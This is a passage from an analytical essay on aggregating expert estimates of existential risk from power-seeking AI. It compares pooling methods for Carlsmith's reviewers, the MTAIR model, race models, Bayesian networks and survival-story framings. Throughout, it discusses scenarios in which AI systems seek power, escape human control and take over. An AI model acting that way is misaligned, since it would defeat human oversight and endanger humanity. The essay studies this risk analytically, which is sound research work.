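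She can also impute the missing answer, but this pulls the result toward whatever value she chooses. The data Good Judgment first sent Carlsmith listed one superforecaster as answering 0.01% to several questions. When Carlsmith read the review, he thought the text supported "no answer" for one question, "less than 0.5%" for another, and "less than 0.5% or 5%" for a third. Nothing in the original spreadsheet showed that 0.01% could stand for a missing answer. AMTAIR's habit of assuming 50% instead pushes the estimate up for someone who left a step blank because it seemed absurd.

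Leaving the cell blank represents the individual more accurately but distorts the group figure. Ten reviewers gave a separate figure for premise 3, conditional on the first two premises, and the median was 57.5%. If Thorstad had left the cell blank instead of writing 0.1%, the median would have been 65%. People who reject a question are the most likely to skip it, so blanks shift the published figure toward the views of those who accept it. Leaving a premise out of a product also has the same effect as giving it 100%, as happened with Wallace. It is safer to report the total as a range, which for Wallace is 0% to 1.7%, depending on premise 6.

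The last option is to let the reviewer redraw the model, as Soares did. His three numbers express his view better than his six, and his reason for merging the steps is informative. However, his estimates can no longer be compared step by step with anyone else's. People also tend to choose a structure that favors their conclusion. Yudkowsky warned that a motivated skeptic will be tempted to list more stages, and a motivated pessimist can just as easily merge them.

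Letting the reviewer redraw the model distorts their views least, so it makes sense to start there. An analyst could ask for an overall probability before showing the reviewer any list of steps, then ask for the reviewer's own model, and then go through Carlsmith's premises. For each premise, the reviewer could answer "too unlikely to picture" or "I don't accept the question" instead of giving a number. The analyst would need to treat those two answers differently when pooling the figures, and couldn't tell from a blank which one the reviewer meant.

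### Old answers to premise 1

Even a complete set of answers goes out of date. In 2021 Wallace gave a 10% chance that APS systems would be possible and affordable by 2070, Aschenbrenner gave 25% and Garfinkel gave 30%. By 2024 Aschenbrenner was arguing publicly that AGI was plausible by 2027. Wallace's 10% is now very hard to defend, because in late 2026 AI agents already plan and carry out long tasks by themselves, and much of the argument is about whether AI will match the best human experts within a few years or a couple of decades.

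Suppose we raise every reviewer's answer to premise 1 to 95% and leave the rest alone.

| Reviewer | Product with original premise 1 | Product with 95% for premise 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 0.00002% | 0.00003% |
| Garfinkel | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| Wallace (premise 6 taken as 100%) | 1.7% | 16% |
| Carlsmith | 5.1% | 7.5% |
| Kokotajlo | 44% | 54% |

The change moves Wallace's risk estimate from a third of Carlsmith's to twice it, but makes no practical difference to Thorstad's. Wallace looked optimistic in 2021 only because of doubts about the date, but was more pessimistic than Carlsmith about what would happen once power-seeking systems were in use.

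The reviewers would not give these new totals today, because the date also affects their other answers. Aschenbrenner expected truly dangerous systems to come well after simpler ones, leaving time to learn from the simpler ones, and called this an important part of his optimism about alignment. Wallace doubted that anyone could build APS systems without also coming to understand their motivations. If companies build APS systems sooner, and without that understanding, then Aschenbrenner's 40% and Wallace's 30% for premise 3 are also out of date.

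## Combining the numbers, and why neither side accepts the result

An analyst can combine the reviewers' answers into one figure in several ordinary ways, but the results differ widely. Nine of Carlsmith's twelve reviewers (Thorstad, Garfinkel, Aschenbrenner, Anonymous 1, Tarsney, Nanda, Levinstein, Lifland and Kokotajlo) gave a number for every premise. From those nine sets of answers, the analyst could report a risk of 13.6% or 1.4%, depending on the method, without making a calculation error.

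### Five ways to average nine people

The last two columns of this table show what happens to each result if the lowest or the highest reviewer drops out.

| Method | All nine | Without Thorstad | Without Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the stated totals | 13.6% | 15.3% | 7.2% |
| Mean of the products | 11.2% | 12.6% | 7.1% |
| Product of the mean answers to each premise | 5.6% | 7.8% | 4.0% |
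| Median stated total | 3.5% | 6.3% | 2.8% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 1.4% | 5.6% | 0.8% |

The mean of the stated totals, 13.6%, is a linear pool with equal weights. It uses each reviewer's overall figure as stated, including any risk that the reviewer thinks the six premises miss. Kokotajlo's 65% accounts for more than half of the mean. Multiplying each reviewer's six answers and averaging the products instead gives 11.2%. Nearly all of the drop comes from Kokotajlo, whose figure falls from 65% to 44%.

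The analyst gets 5.6% by averaging the nine answers to each premise and multiplying the six averages. This assumes that the reviewers deserve equal weight on every premise, however much they disagreed about the earlier ones. Dietrich and List (2013) develop a general version of this method, which they call premise-based pooling. The group first settles its probabilities for the basic events, then uses those to constrain the probabilities of everything that follows from the events. That makes sense if the group agrees on which events are basic, but Soares and Carlsmith don't, since Soares merged several of Carlsmith's premises.

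The median depends only on the middle of the ranked estimates. It would still be 3.5% if Thorstad had said 3% instead of 0.00002%, or if Kokotajlo had said 10% instead of 65%. This protects the result from one eccentric answer, but it also hides the fact that some reviewers are extremely worried.

The geometric mean works with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The analyst multiplies the nine odds together, takes the ninth root and converts the answer back into a probability. The result depends on the ratios between people's odds, so very small probabilities have a great deal of influence. If Thorstad had written 0.1% rather than one in five million, the result would be 3.6% instead of 1.4%, while the mean of the totals would barely change. A single answer of exactly zero would make the whole result zero.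 The method is reasonable if the difference between Thorstad's number and 0.1% reflects evidence that Thorstad has. But people rarely choose between such small numbers with much care, and one superforecaster's 0.01% partly reflected questions the forecaster hadn't answered.

Using only complete rows also leaves out Wallace, Anonymous 2 and Soares, who skipped or merged premises. Their stated totals were 2%, less than 0.001% and more than 77%, so this removes the highest figure and one of the two lowest. Including them raises the mean of the stated totals to about 17%, lowers the median to 2.75%, and slightly lowers the geometric mean of the odds, to 1.3%. None of these calculations can correct for Open Philanthropy's choice of which twelve people to ask.

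### How averaging links two unrelated steps

The mean of the products is 11.2%, twice the product of the means (5.6%), even though both are calculated from the same 54 answers. A smaller example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and two camps agree that the steps are independent.

| | Step one | Step two | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried camp | 90% | 80% | 72% |
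| Skeptical camp | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Average | 50% | 45% | 36.5% |

In the first two rows, the last number is the product of the other two. In the bottom row it isn't, because 50% times 45% is 22.5%, not 36.5%. If an analyst adopts the averages in the bottom row as her own beliefs, she must think step two has a 73% chance of happening if step one does, since 36.5% is 73% of 50%. Learning that step one had happened would therefore raise her probability for step two from 45% to 73%, which means she treats the first step as strong evidence for the second. The same news would leave the worried camp at 80% and the skeptical camp at 10%, because both camps regard the steps as unrelated.

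The philosophers Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling* (2024), set out the algebra behind this. If one camp has weight *w* and the other has weight 1 − *w*, the gap between the average of the joint probabilities and the product of the averages is:

*w* × (1 − *w*) × (difference over step one) × (difference over step two)

Here that product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 14 percentage points, which is the gap between 36.5% and 22.5%. The gap is zero only if one camp has all the weight or the camps agree about one of the steps. If one camp is more worried about one step and the other camp about the other, the gap is negative, and averaging makes each step look like evidence against the other.

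Carlsmith's premises aren't meant to be independent, because each answer already assumes the earlier premises, but the averaging method still affects how much weight each reviewer gets. The mean of the products gives each reviewer a ninth of the weight on premise 1, and on later premises it gives more weight to reviewers who assigned the earlier ones high probabilities. By premise 6, Kokotajlo and Lifland together have 71% of the weight and Thorstad has almost none. Averaging premise by premise gives each reviewer a ninth of the weight on every premise.

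Both camps will usually dislike a compromise figure, but they can object to more than its size. At the pooled probability of 36.5%, a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if both steps happen is $36.50. A member of the skeptical camp who bought the ticket at that price would expect to lose $35.50, and a member of the worried camp who sold it would expect to lose the same amount. Elkin and Pettigrew call the requirement that no member should expect such a loss "No Regrets", and no linear pool meets it unless the members agree. The move from 45% to 73% raises a different kind of objection, because it is a claim about how the world works that neither camp made.

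### Whether step one is evidence about who is right

Robert Laddaga objected in 1977 that averaging people's probabilities can lose their judgments of independence, and Lehrer and Wagner replied in *Probability amalgamation and the independence issue* (1983). They considered methods in which the group's probability for a proposition depends only on its members' probabilities for that proposition. They showed that, unless the group gives up another condition that they and Laddaga both wanted, the only such methods that always preserve the members' judgments of independence are "dictatorial" ones, in which one person's opinion becomes the group's. They added that in a large class of problems nobody has established beforehand which events are independent. This is true of AI risk, where Carlsmith himself suspected that hidden factors might connect some of his premises.

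A more direct reply is that the analyst belongs to neither camp and started out thinking each was equally likely to be right. The worried camp gave step one a 90% chance and the skeptical camp gave it 10%, so if step one happens, her weight on the worried camp should rise from 50% to 90% by Bayes' rule. Her probability for step two is then 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 10%, or 73%. On this account, she has learned which camp to trust more, but nothing about how step one causes step two.

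Elkin and Pettigrew illustrate this with a horse race. Daniel thought a horse called Sugar had very probably won the day before, and Fang thought she very probably hadn't. Once they learn that she won, it seems right to give Daniel's opinion of today's race more weight. A theorem by Raiffa shows that linear pooling changes the weights this way automatically, as long as the analyst averages first and then updates the average. If the analyst instead waits for the news, asks the camps again and still gives them equal weight, she gets 45% for step two.

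Another of their examples shows where the reply fails. Bill and Sue disagree about a biased coin and about today's weather. Bill gives heads 25% and rain 70%, while Sue gives heads 60% and rain 40%. Their averages are 42.5% for heads, 55% for rain and 20.75% for both. If the coin lands heads, these averages imply that the chance of rain falls to about 49%, because Sue did better on the coin and doubts that it will rain. But doing better on the coin doesn't show that Sue is better at forecasting the weather.

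The reply works if each camp's answers come from a single view that is likely to be right or wrong as a whole, and if the weights represent the chance that the view is right. It fails if the steps require unrelated kinds of knowledge. It also fails if the weights are a courtesy, like equal votes on a committee, because being right about step one doesn't entitle a member to more votes.

Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast did well on technology and badly on society. A forecaster who is right about the technical premises of AI risk should therefore probably get some extra weight on the later ones, but not full credit.

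For premise 1, the change in weights makes only a modest difference. If it became certain that APS systems will be possible and affordable by 2070, and the nine reviewers' other answers stayed the same, the mean of the products would rise from 11.2% to 18.1% for an analyst who updates the old average, and to 16.0% for one who keeps the reviewers at equal weights. The two figures are close because the reviewers who were most confident about premise 1 weren't consistently the most worried about the other premises. Anonymous 1, for example, gave premise 1 a 90% chance but had a total of only about 2%.

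Whichever calculation she chooses, she has to stick to it. Elkin and Pettigrew describe a bookmaker who notices that Bill and Sue average their joint probabilities but still treat the coin and the weather as unrelated. Bill and Sue therefore regard two prices as fair for each of the four combinations, such as heads with rain. One comes from averaging their joint probabilities, and the other from multiplying their average probabilities for the coin and the weather. The bookmaker buys a $1,000 ticket on each combination at the lower price. The four tickets cost $947.50 and one of them must pay out, so Bill and Sue lose $52.50 whatever happens. Either set of prices adds up to $1,000, so using only one would have been safe. A briefing has the same fault if it lists the reviewers' average answer for each premise in a table and puts their average total underneath, because multiplying the answers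 in the table gives 5.6%, while the total underneath is 13.6%.

### Filling in a skeptic's blank

Combining the numbers assumes that everyone answered the same questions. If a skeptic's model lacks one of the variables, someone has to decide what to enter for that variable before averaging.

In another invented example, companies deploy AI systems that seek power in step one, and those systems take over in step two. A worried author gives the steps 60% and 50%, which multiply to 30%. A skeptic says that "systems that seek power" isn't a useful category and leaves step one blank. When pressed to assume that such systems exist anyway, she gives step two 20%. A modeler could fill the blank in at least three ways.

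| What the modeler assumes | Skeptic's step one | Skeptic's total | Average of the two totals | Product of the average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She thinks step one is nearly impossible | 1% | 0.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| She has no idea | 50% | 10% | 20% | 19.3% |
| She would accept the worried author's answer | 60% | 12% | 21% | 21% |

The skeptic's own total varies by a factor of 60, although she has said nothing new. The combined figure varies by less, because the worried author's 30% dominates it, but the modeler can still nearly double it by choosing a different row and column. Leaving the blank alone is not neutral, because it gives the same result as copying the worried author's answer into the skeptic's row. Only the worried author's 60% then counts toward the average for step one, and the product is 60% × 35%, or 21%.

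Statisticians and philosophers have looked for less arbitrary methods. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss two climate scientists who considered different ranges of sea-level rise. Xia gives a 10% chance to a rise of less than 1 centimeter over ten years and 30% to a rise of 1 to 2 centimeters. Yoaav gives 50% to a rise of 1 to 2 centimeters and 40% to anything higher. In 2006, Osherson and Vardi proposed finding the consistent probabilities closest to the answers people gave. Applied to Xia's and Yoaav's answers with squared distances, their method gives a 44% chance of a rise above 2 centimeters.

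But Xia's two answers leave 60% for that range, even though she never mentioned it. If the analyst includes that 60% and averages it with Yoaav's 40%, the chance becomes 50%. Pettigrew objects that a method shouldn't give different results depending on whether someone spells out what their answers already imply.

One proposal is to complete each person's probabilities before pooling them, by spreading any unassigned probability as evenly as their answers allow. This works well for sea level, where the ranges are clear and cover everything that could happen. For AI, the result depends on which outcomes the modeler lists. Suppose a skeptic gives 80% to "AI changes the economy gradually" and has no opinion about anything else. If AI takeover is the only other outcome on the list, it gets the remaining 20%. If the list also includes a long stagnation, a ban on advanced AI, and a war that halts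 research, takeover gets 5%.

Xia's missing answer was easy to fill in because her other answers determined it. When a skeptic rejects a category, there is no such answer to work out. The analyst could use only the questions that both people answered, but for Carlsmith and many skeptics that leaves at most the question about the final outcome.

### The 2023 MTAIR model

The numerical model that the MTAIR team published in 2023, described in *A model-based approach to AI existential risk*, is the most ambitious attempt to combine Carlsmith's chain, his reviewers' judgments and outside-view doubts in one calculation. Like the team's earlier map, it runs in Analytica, and anyone can open it in a web browser. It has about 150 parts, but most users need only a few controls on the front page.

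The user sets six sliders, one for each of Carlsmith's premises, and the model multiplies the values. The user can then bring in the reviewers' estimates, individually or as a group. Where a reviewer didn't accept Carlsmith's steps, the model shows "null" instead of a total.

The team gives the median among the reviewers as 9.15%, far above the median of the reviewers' stated totals, which is 3.5% for the nine with complete rows and 2.75% for all twelve. The 9.15% most likely comes from multiplying the median answers to each premise, since the model has a setting that uses the reviewers' median answers. For the nine complete rows, those medians are 65%, 80%, 65%, 63%, 50% and 90%, which multiply to 9.6%, close to the published figure but not an exact match. Quoting 9.15% as what the typical reviewer believed would overstate it about threefold.

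The model also has a setting for the spread of expert opinion. For each premise, it treats the reviewers' answers as a sample from a wider population of experts and fits a smooth curve to them. It then draws from the six curves many times and multiplies each set of draws. According to the resulting graph, about 10% of experts would put the risk above 17%, and about 5% would put it above 27%. Adding uncertainty to every premise this way also lowers the median result.

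Three of the twelve real reviewers stated totals of 30% or more. Twelve people is a small sample, but the model would tend to understate the number of very worried experts anyway, because it draws the six answers independently. A simulated expert can have Kokotajlo's answer to premise 3 and something like Thorstad's answer to premise 5. Real reviewers who gave one premise a high probability often did the same for others, which makes high totals more common among them than among the simulated experts and also explains the gap between 11.2% and 5.6%.

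The outside view enters separately. The team discusses five classes that people have put AI catastrophe into:

- the arrival of a new, more intelligent species
- arguments that humanity faces extinction
- claims that the present century is the most important in history
- long-range predictions about the future in general
- predictions that a technology will transform society

Humans have displaced many other species, which suggests a high risk, but predictions about extinction have a poor record, which suggests a low one. The user summarizes such considerations as two credences between 0 and 1, where 0 means they imply no risk and 1 means they imply certain catastrophe.

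Finally, the user sets weights. The outside view has a fixed weight of 1, so giving the Carlsmith-based part a weight of 3 makes it count three times as much. Within that part, the user can weight their own answers against those of each reviewer. They can also weight the two outside-view credences. The model then outputs a risk from Carlsmith's premises, a risk from the outside view and a combined figure.

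The ordinary weighted averages below show how much the result depends on the weights. They combine Carlsmith's 5.1% with two invented credences, 20% from the comparison with a new species and 0.5% from the record of failed predictions.

| Weight on Carlsmith's premises against outside view | Both comparisons count equally | Only failed predictions count |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 6.4% | 4.0% |
| 1 to 1 | 7.7% | 2.8% |

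The workshop discussants who recommended equal weights did so partly because financial markets weren't behaving as if transformative AI were near. In this example, following their advice lowers the risk in one column and raises it in the other, so giving the outside view more weight doesn't always favor skeptics. The model records the user's judgment about which comparisons are relevant but is little help in making that judgment.

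It is also hard to say what credence a skeptic should enter. Believing that 95% of arguments like Carlsmith's turn out to be wrong is not the same as assigning a 5% chance to catastrophe, because a catastrophe might happen even if his argument is wrong. The 95% figure doesn't measure how likely that is.

*A model-based approach to AI existential risk* says it is "pretty much impossible" to merge an inside view with an outside view "in any deep way", and presents its weights as one attempt that others might improve on. It also warns that the reviewers' estimates vary so much that any expected utility based on an aggregate of them would be hard to call credible. Two experts on AI risk often differ by as much as 15% and 80%, a gap seldom seen between weather forecasters predicting the same rain. Expected utility is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability, and is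 the usual way to turn a risk estimate into a decision.

The team based its hopes for the approach partly on a success in another field. Environmental groups, oil companies, fishermen and government agencies had disagreed for decades about what to do with the huge oil platforms off Santa Barbara. A model of the problem refocused the discussion on specific assumptions, objectives and options, and 20 of the 22 organizations involved eventually supported the same plan, which California wrote into law. But the organizations already agreed that the platforms existed, and they needed to agree only on a plan, not on a single probability.

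### The case against a middle ground

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that people can find a sensible position halfway between their view and that of *AI 2027*. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they call this "surprisingly hard", though many have tried. Each view is a coherent account of how technology affects society, and the two accounts involve different causes. Someone who combines parts of both risks producing an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge".

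In *AI 2027*, for example, self-improving AI is central because it speeds up everything else. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to matter much less because they think the main obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the technology, where a better technical design can't remove them. A merged model could make the obstacles half as strong, but nobody has an argument for that strength. Averaging dates has the same problem. If one person expects AI to transform the economy in 2030 and another expects 2070, a government that prepared for the average, 2050, would be following advice that neither gave.

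Narayanan and Kapoor add that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong "wholesale" than slightly wrong. They think this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. These remarks are an objection to averaging premise by premise, which creates an imaginary forecaster who holds a bit of each view. They are a weaker objection to averaging the totals, because the 36.5% in the two-camp example can mean an even chance of a world where the risk is 72% and one where it is 1%, rather than a single moderately dangerous world. And if each view is either right or wrong as a whole, an analyst is right to shift her weights when step one happens.

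Their case has limits. They say that a middle position is hard to find, not that none exists. They also accept that someone can consistently agree with them about the economy and disagree about safety, so at least one mixture of the views is coherent. And people can agree on a good deal without sharing a long-run model. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), which Kapoor and Narayanan wrote with members of the *AI 2027* team, finds substantial agreement about policy priorities and near-term AI capabilities.

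Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest that, for a reader who wants a moderate position, theirs may already be one. They expect AI to have larger effects on work than many economists do. They might be near the middle of a group that also included Thorstad and a few economists, and that group's average would be very different from the average of a group that included Soares and Kokotajlo.

### The best case for averaging

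The strongest arguments for linear pooling are about accuracy. Elkin and Pettigrew present a theorem that Pettigrew proved in 2019. If a group adopts probabilities that aren't a weighted average of its members' probabilities, there is always some alternative that every member expects to be more accurate, whereas no such alternative exists if it adopts a weighted average. The theorem holds for many ways of measuring accuracy, including squared error.

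This rules out very little for a single probability, because every number between the two camps' totals of 72% and 1% is a weighted average of them. It rules out more when the group needs several connected probabilities, such as those for the four possible results of the two steps: both happen, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does.

| | Both | Only step one | Only step two | Neither |
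|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried camp | 72% | 18% | 8% | 2% |
| Skeptical camp | 1% | 9% | 9% | 81% |
| Average of the camps | 36.5% | 13.5% | 8.5% | 41.5% |
| Product of the average steps | 22.5% | 27.5% | 22.5% | 27.5% |

Suppose a forecast of all four results is scored by the sum of its squared errors. Each camp expects a forecast to do worse the further it is from the camp's own probabilities. The sum of the squared differences between a camp's row and the averages is 0.28 for both camps. For the product of the average steps, it is 0.34 for the worried camp and 0.38 for the skeptical one. Both camps would therefore choose the averages, even though these include a link between the steps that neither camp believes in. The skeptical camp would accept a 36.5% risk of catastrophe instead of 22.5% because the averages also give much more weight to the result it expects, in which neither step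 happens. If the score covered only the risk of catastrophe, the skeptical camp would prefer the 22.5%.

The other argument is that an average does better than a member of the group picked at random. The nine reviewers' stated totals have a mean of 13.6%. If no catastrophe happens by 2070, the squared error of the mean will be 0.018, and the average of the nine individual squared errors will be 0.060. If a catastrophe does happen, they will be 0.746 and 0.788. The mean has the smaller error in both cases, as it would for any set of numbers that weren't all the same. An official who knows nothing about AI and can't tell which reviewer to believe is therefore better off with the mean than with a reviewer chosen at random. But that is a low standard, because seven of the nine reviewers will have been closer than the mean if there is no catastrophe, and the other two, Lifland and Kokotajlo, will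 have been closer if there is one.

*Opinion Pooling* also describes a limit on how far the official can take this. Several researchers have proved that an official who would adopt any one expert's probability on hearing it alone cannot consistently also adopt the average on hearing from two, unless the official was certain beforehand that the two would agree. One reason is that experts can have separate evidence. If a doctor is 97% sure of the right dose and an equally good colleague is independently 96% sure, the patient should probably be more than 97% sure, but no average of the two numbers can exceed 97%. Carlsmith's reviewers had all just read the same report, so their agreement would justify a much smaller increase in confidence. The size of that increase depends on what else each of them knew, and the form had no question about that.

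## Testing how far the answer depends on the model's shape

Averaging the reviewers' estimates in different ways doesn't change Carlsmith's six steps, so an analyst also needs to test how much of the answer comes from the steps themselves. Ideally, the analyst would change the structure and keep the numbers the same. This is hard because a new structure nearly always needs new numbers, and it is then easy to mistake a change caused by the numbers for one caused by the structure.

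### Letting alignment and catastrophe race

Carlsmith's chain has a deadline, 2070, but no other dates, so it does not separately represent a world where alignment is hard but researchers solve it in 2050, a few years before some system would have taken over. In 2023 Alex Bates, whose background is in health economics, built a model that represents such cases separately.

The model runs three sequences of events side by side. One ends in a catastrophe caused by AI that nobody controls, another in a solution to alignment so complete that this risk disappears, and the third in some other disaster, such as a nuclear war or a permanent totalitarian state. Whichever finishes first decides the outcome, and a computer repeats the simulation thousands of times with different dates. The risk of a catastrophe from uncontrolled AI is 9.8% without the dates and 6.7% with them.

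To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a chain without dates gives a 9% risk. The catastrophe, if one is coming, is equally likely to happen in 2045, 2055 or 2065, and researchers are equally likely to solve alignment in 2050, 2060 or 2070. Alignment comes first in three of the nine possible pairs of dates, which lowers the risk to 6%. An analyst who used only the middle dates, 2055 and 2060, would conclude that the solution comes too late and leave the risk at 9%.

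Bates took the real inputs from a 2022 survey of 42 people, described in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. The respondents read online communities that often discuss AI risk, and 14 considered themselves at least marginally expert. Their median dates were 2054 to 2057 for a catastrophe and 2060 for alignment. Bates admits that the survey had faults. It didn't ask people to assume that AI would arrive by 2070, and respondents had different ideas of what "alignment" meant. Only some assumed that no other disaster would come first. Some gave no date for alignment, which Bates took to mean "never".

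Bates fixed the probability of each step at its survey average so that only the dates would differ between the two versions. But the race version also needs inputs that the chain version doesn't, including the rates of other disasters, which Bates took from published estimates. Part of the fall from 9.8% to 6.7% is risk that has moved to those other disasters.

The result also depends on drawing the dates separately, so that one run can combine one respondent's early solution with another's late catastrophe. If faster AI progress brings both dates forward together, alignment may never be solved in time. Suppose the solution in the invented example always comes five years after the catastrophe would have happened. Each set of dates is the same as before, but the risk is 9% again.

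The race may also count the chance of solving alignment twice. A respondent who thought AI unlikely to escape control may already have been expecting researchers to solve alignment in time, in which case the race lowers the estimated risk again for the same reason. To avoid this, the survey would have had to ask how likely a catastrophe is if nobody solves alignment first.

Still, the race model, unlike the chain model, can be used to estimate how delaying AI would change the risk. When Bates moved the invention of AI from 2024 to 2070, the risk roughly halved because researchers had longer to work on alignment. This assumes that more time is enough for them to make progress. Someone who thinks researchers can learn to align advanced systems only by studying those systems would expect a delay to help much less.

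### Adding causes to a step

Another way to change a model's shape is to add the causes behind each number. A specialist in modeling uncertain reasoning, who claimed no expertise in AI, built such a Bayesian network for an essay contest in 2022 and introduced it with a small example.

In the example, AGI has a 30% chance of being feasible by some date. If it is feasible, there is an 80% chance that somebody builds it, which makes 24% overall. The modeler then adds a second cause, whether people have an incentive to build it, and gives that a 60% chance. If AGI is feasible, the chance that somebody builds it is now 90% with the incentive and 5% without:

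0.3 × (0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.05) = 16.8%

The answer fell because the new numbers imply a 56% chance that somebody builds feasible AGI, down from 80% in the old model. Adding the arrow didn't lower it, so the modeler is wrong to conclude that 24% was an overestimate caused by leaving out the incentive. The new numbers are incompatible with the old 80%, because with a 60% chance of an incentive and a 5% chance of building without one, the chance that somebody builds feasible AGI can't exceed 62%, even if an incentive guarantees success. Someone who still believed the 80% would have to choose numbers that average to it, such as 90% with the incentive and 65% without, and would get 24% again.

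If a cause affects only one step, adding it to the model changes the answer only by changing someone's estimate of that step's probability. That can be a good reason to add it, since a person who had forgotten about incentives may realize that an estimate of 80% was too high.

Averaging over a cause can change the answer when that cause affects several steps. Suppose the incentive also affects whether companies deploy the AGI they build, with a 90% chance if the incentive exists and 40% if it doesn't, or 70% on average. Multiplying the averages gives 80% × 70%, a 56% chance that somebody both builds and deploys feasible AGI. Calculating the cases with and without the incentive separately, then adding them, gives 0.6 × 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.40, or 59%. The second figure is higher because the incentive is more likely to exist if somebody has built AGI, which makes deployment more likely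 too.

A careful person could have reached 59% without a graph by multiplying the 80% chance that somebody builds AGI by the 74% chance of deployment *if somebody has built it*. A chain with the right conditional probabilities always gives the same total as the network, so the network's advantage is in helping people get those probabilities right.

The full network has eleven variables. A catastrophe requires that somebody builds AGI, its goals are misaligned, it can escape human control, and its surroundings give it enough power to do catastrophic damage. All four conditions depend on a viable design. The chance that people have an incentive to build and use the system is 1% if they know that it is misaligned and uncontrollable, and 80% if they can't tell.

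The network gives a risk of 1.68% by 2070 and 6.53% by 2100. Multiplying its central values for 2070 by hand gives 1.6%, which is close enough to use for experiments.

| Change to the 2070 values | Risk |
|---|---|
| None | 1.6% |
| Each condition keeps its overall probability, but no condition affects another and they share no causes | 0.5% |
| A viable design and affordable hardware have a joint probability of 65%, instead of 65% each | 2.4% |
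| The surroundings have a 50% chance of giving AGI enough power, instead of 20% | 3.9% |
| Both of the last two changes | 6.1% |
| People can always see a system's dangerous features | 0.2% |
| People can never see them | 2.9% |

Only the 0.5% figure comes from changing the structure alone. Removing the links cuts the risk by two thirds, so the network's shared causes raise its risk estimate, mainly because a viable design makes several of the other conditions possible at once. The network's low total therefore shouldn't be credited to its more realistic structure.

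The network's total is low because of its inputs. Carlsmith's 65% for premise 1 is the chance that APS systems will be both possible and affordable. The network uses 65% for a viable design and another 65% for affordability, which multiply to 42%. The 20% for dangerous surroundings is the modeler's own estimate, and the modeler allows for values as high as 50% and calls for more research. Using 65% for viability and affordability combined, and 50% for dangerous surroundings, gives a total of 6.1%, above Carlsmith's 5.1%, with no change to the network's structure.

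Similarly, the risk nearly quadruples between 2070 and 2100 because the modeler assumes that five basic inputs will keep rising at a steady rate, and their increases multiply. The published margins of error, 1.25 percentage points for 2070 and 4.32 for 2100, reflect uncertainty about the inputs but not about the causal arrows, which are the same in every run.

### Things that must go wrong and things that must go right

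Carlsmith asks what would have to happen for AI to cause a catastrophe. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, ask how humanity might survive, and find four main ways. Scientific barriers or a ban on AI research could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. If extremely powerful AI does arrive, its goals might keep it from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable any system that aimed to do so. Cappelen and his co-authors think this framing puts the burden of proof on optimists, who have to explain which of the four will save us.

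The arithmetic is the same as in Carlsmith's chain. Any one of the four ways to survive is enough, so a catastrophe requires all of them to fail. If each has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. Adding up the chances of survival gives the same result, because the first way works in 50% of cases, the second in another 25%, the third in 12.5% and the fourth in 6.25%, which leaves 6.25% for catastrophe. Choosing to describe survival instead of catastrophe can't change the risk when one description is the exact negation of the other and every step has a single number.

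The model's shape can change the numbers people give. Lifland thought that asking about catastrophe leads readers to picture one system or one group of systems, when safety requires that *nobody* deploys a dangerous one. Suppose there are twenty developers, each with an independent 5% chance of deploying a dangerous system. A reader who pictures one developer will say 5%, but the chance that at least one of them deploys such a system is 64%. People's usual reluctance to give very high probabilities makes the underestimate worse.

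Soares and Carlsmith disagree about substance as well as framing. Soares puts the chance of an AI catastrophe in our lifetimes above 90%, because he thinks survival needs many things to go right together. For example, a leading developer needs a workable plan and enough time, researchers need to solve the technical problem, and managers need to be able to tell a real solution from a fake one. This differs from saying that catastrophe needs several things to go wrong together, since one success would then be enough to prevent it. If each of the three safeguards described earlier has a 50% chance of working, the risk is 87.5% when all three must work and 12.5% when one is enough.

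Soares accepts that his requirements are linked, because a world competent enough to meet one is more likely to meet the others. Suppose the world has an even chance of being competent, and each of three requirements has an 80% chance of being met if it is and a 20% chance if it isn't. Each requirement then has a 50% chance overall. Compared with treating the requirements as independent, including this link lowers the risk from 87.5% to 74% if all three must go right to avoid catastrophe, and raises it from 12.5% to 26% if all three must go wrong to cause one. An analyst who leaves out the shared cause will therefore exaggerate the disagreement between the two descriptions.

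Both descriptions can also be true at different levels. Humanity may need only one of the four ways to survive, while each way needs several things to go right. If each way has three independent requirements, each with a 50% chance, then each way works only 12.5% of the time, and the chance that all four fail is 59%. That is more than nine times the original 6.25%, although every number entered is still 50%. Dividing a way into requirements shouldn't change its overall probability, so someone who believed the original 50% would have to give each requirement about 79%.

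Grossi's *What are the odds?* (2025) varies the same model by applying the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probabilities when there is no reason to think one more likely than another.

| Version of the four-way model | Risk |
|---|---|
| Each way to survive has a 50% chance | 6.25% |
| Half of oversight methods rely on aligned AI, so they can't work if alignment has failed | 9.4% |
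| A third of methods rely on aligned AI, a third on a ban, and a third on neither | 10.4% |
| The original four ways, plus a 50% chance of surviving in some unknown way | 3.1% |
| The original four ways, plus four unknown ways at 50% each | 0.39% |

The second and third rows are less persuasive than they look. Cappelen and colleagues ask how likely oversight is to work *given that alignment and a ban have failed*. Someone who answered 50% had already ruled out methods that depend on alignment or a ban, and so has no reason to lower the answer. The revision affects only someone who entered 50% by rule. The last two rows are a greater problem for the model because nobody knows how many unknown ways to survive there are, and Grossi concludes that no number or range for them has a sensible basis.

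Grossi also notes that the ways to survive can interfere with one another. If a warning incident leads to a ban, AI research may lose its funding. If somebody later builds a powerful system anyway, people may be worse at overseeing it than if they had never attempted a ban. Cappelen and colleagues describe interference in the other direction, where safety technology that stops an AI from destroying a small city may also remove the shock that would have led to a ban. An analyst testing a policy therefore can't raise the probability of one way to survive without adjusting the others.

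### What happens when each step has a range

People who are unsure of a probability often give a range, and many modelers then draw values from the ranges at random. This can make the risk look much lower without any new evidence about AI.

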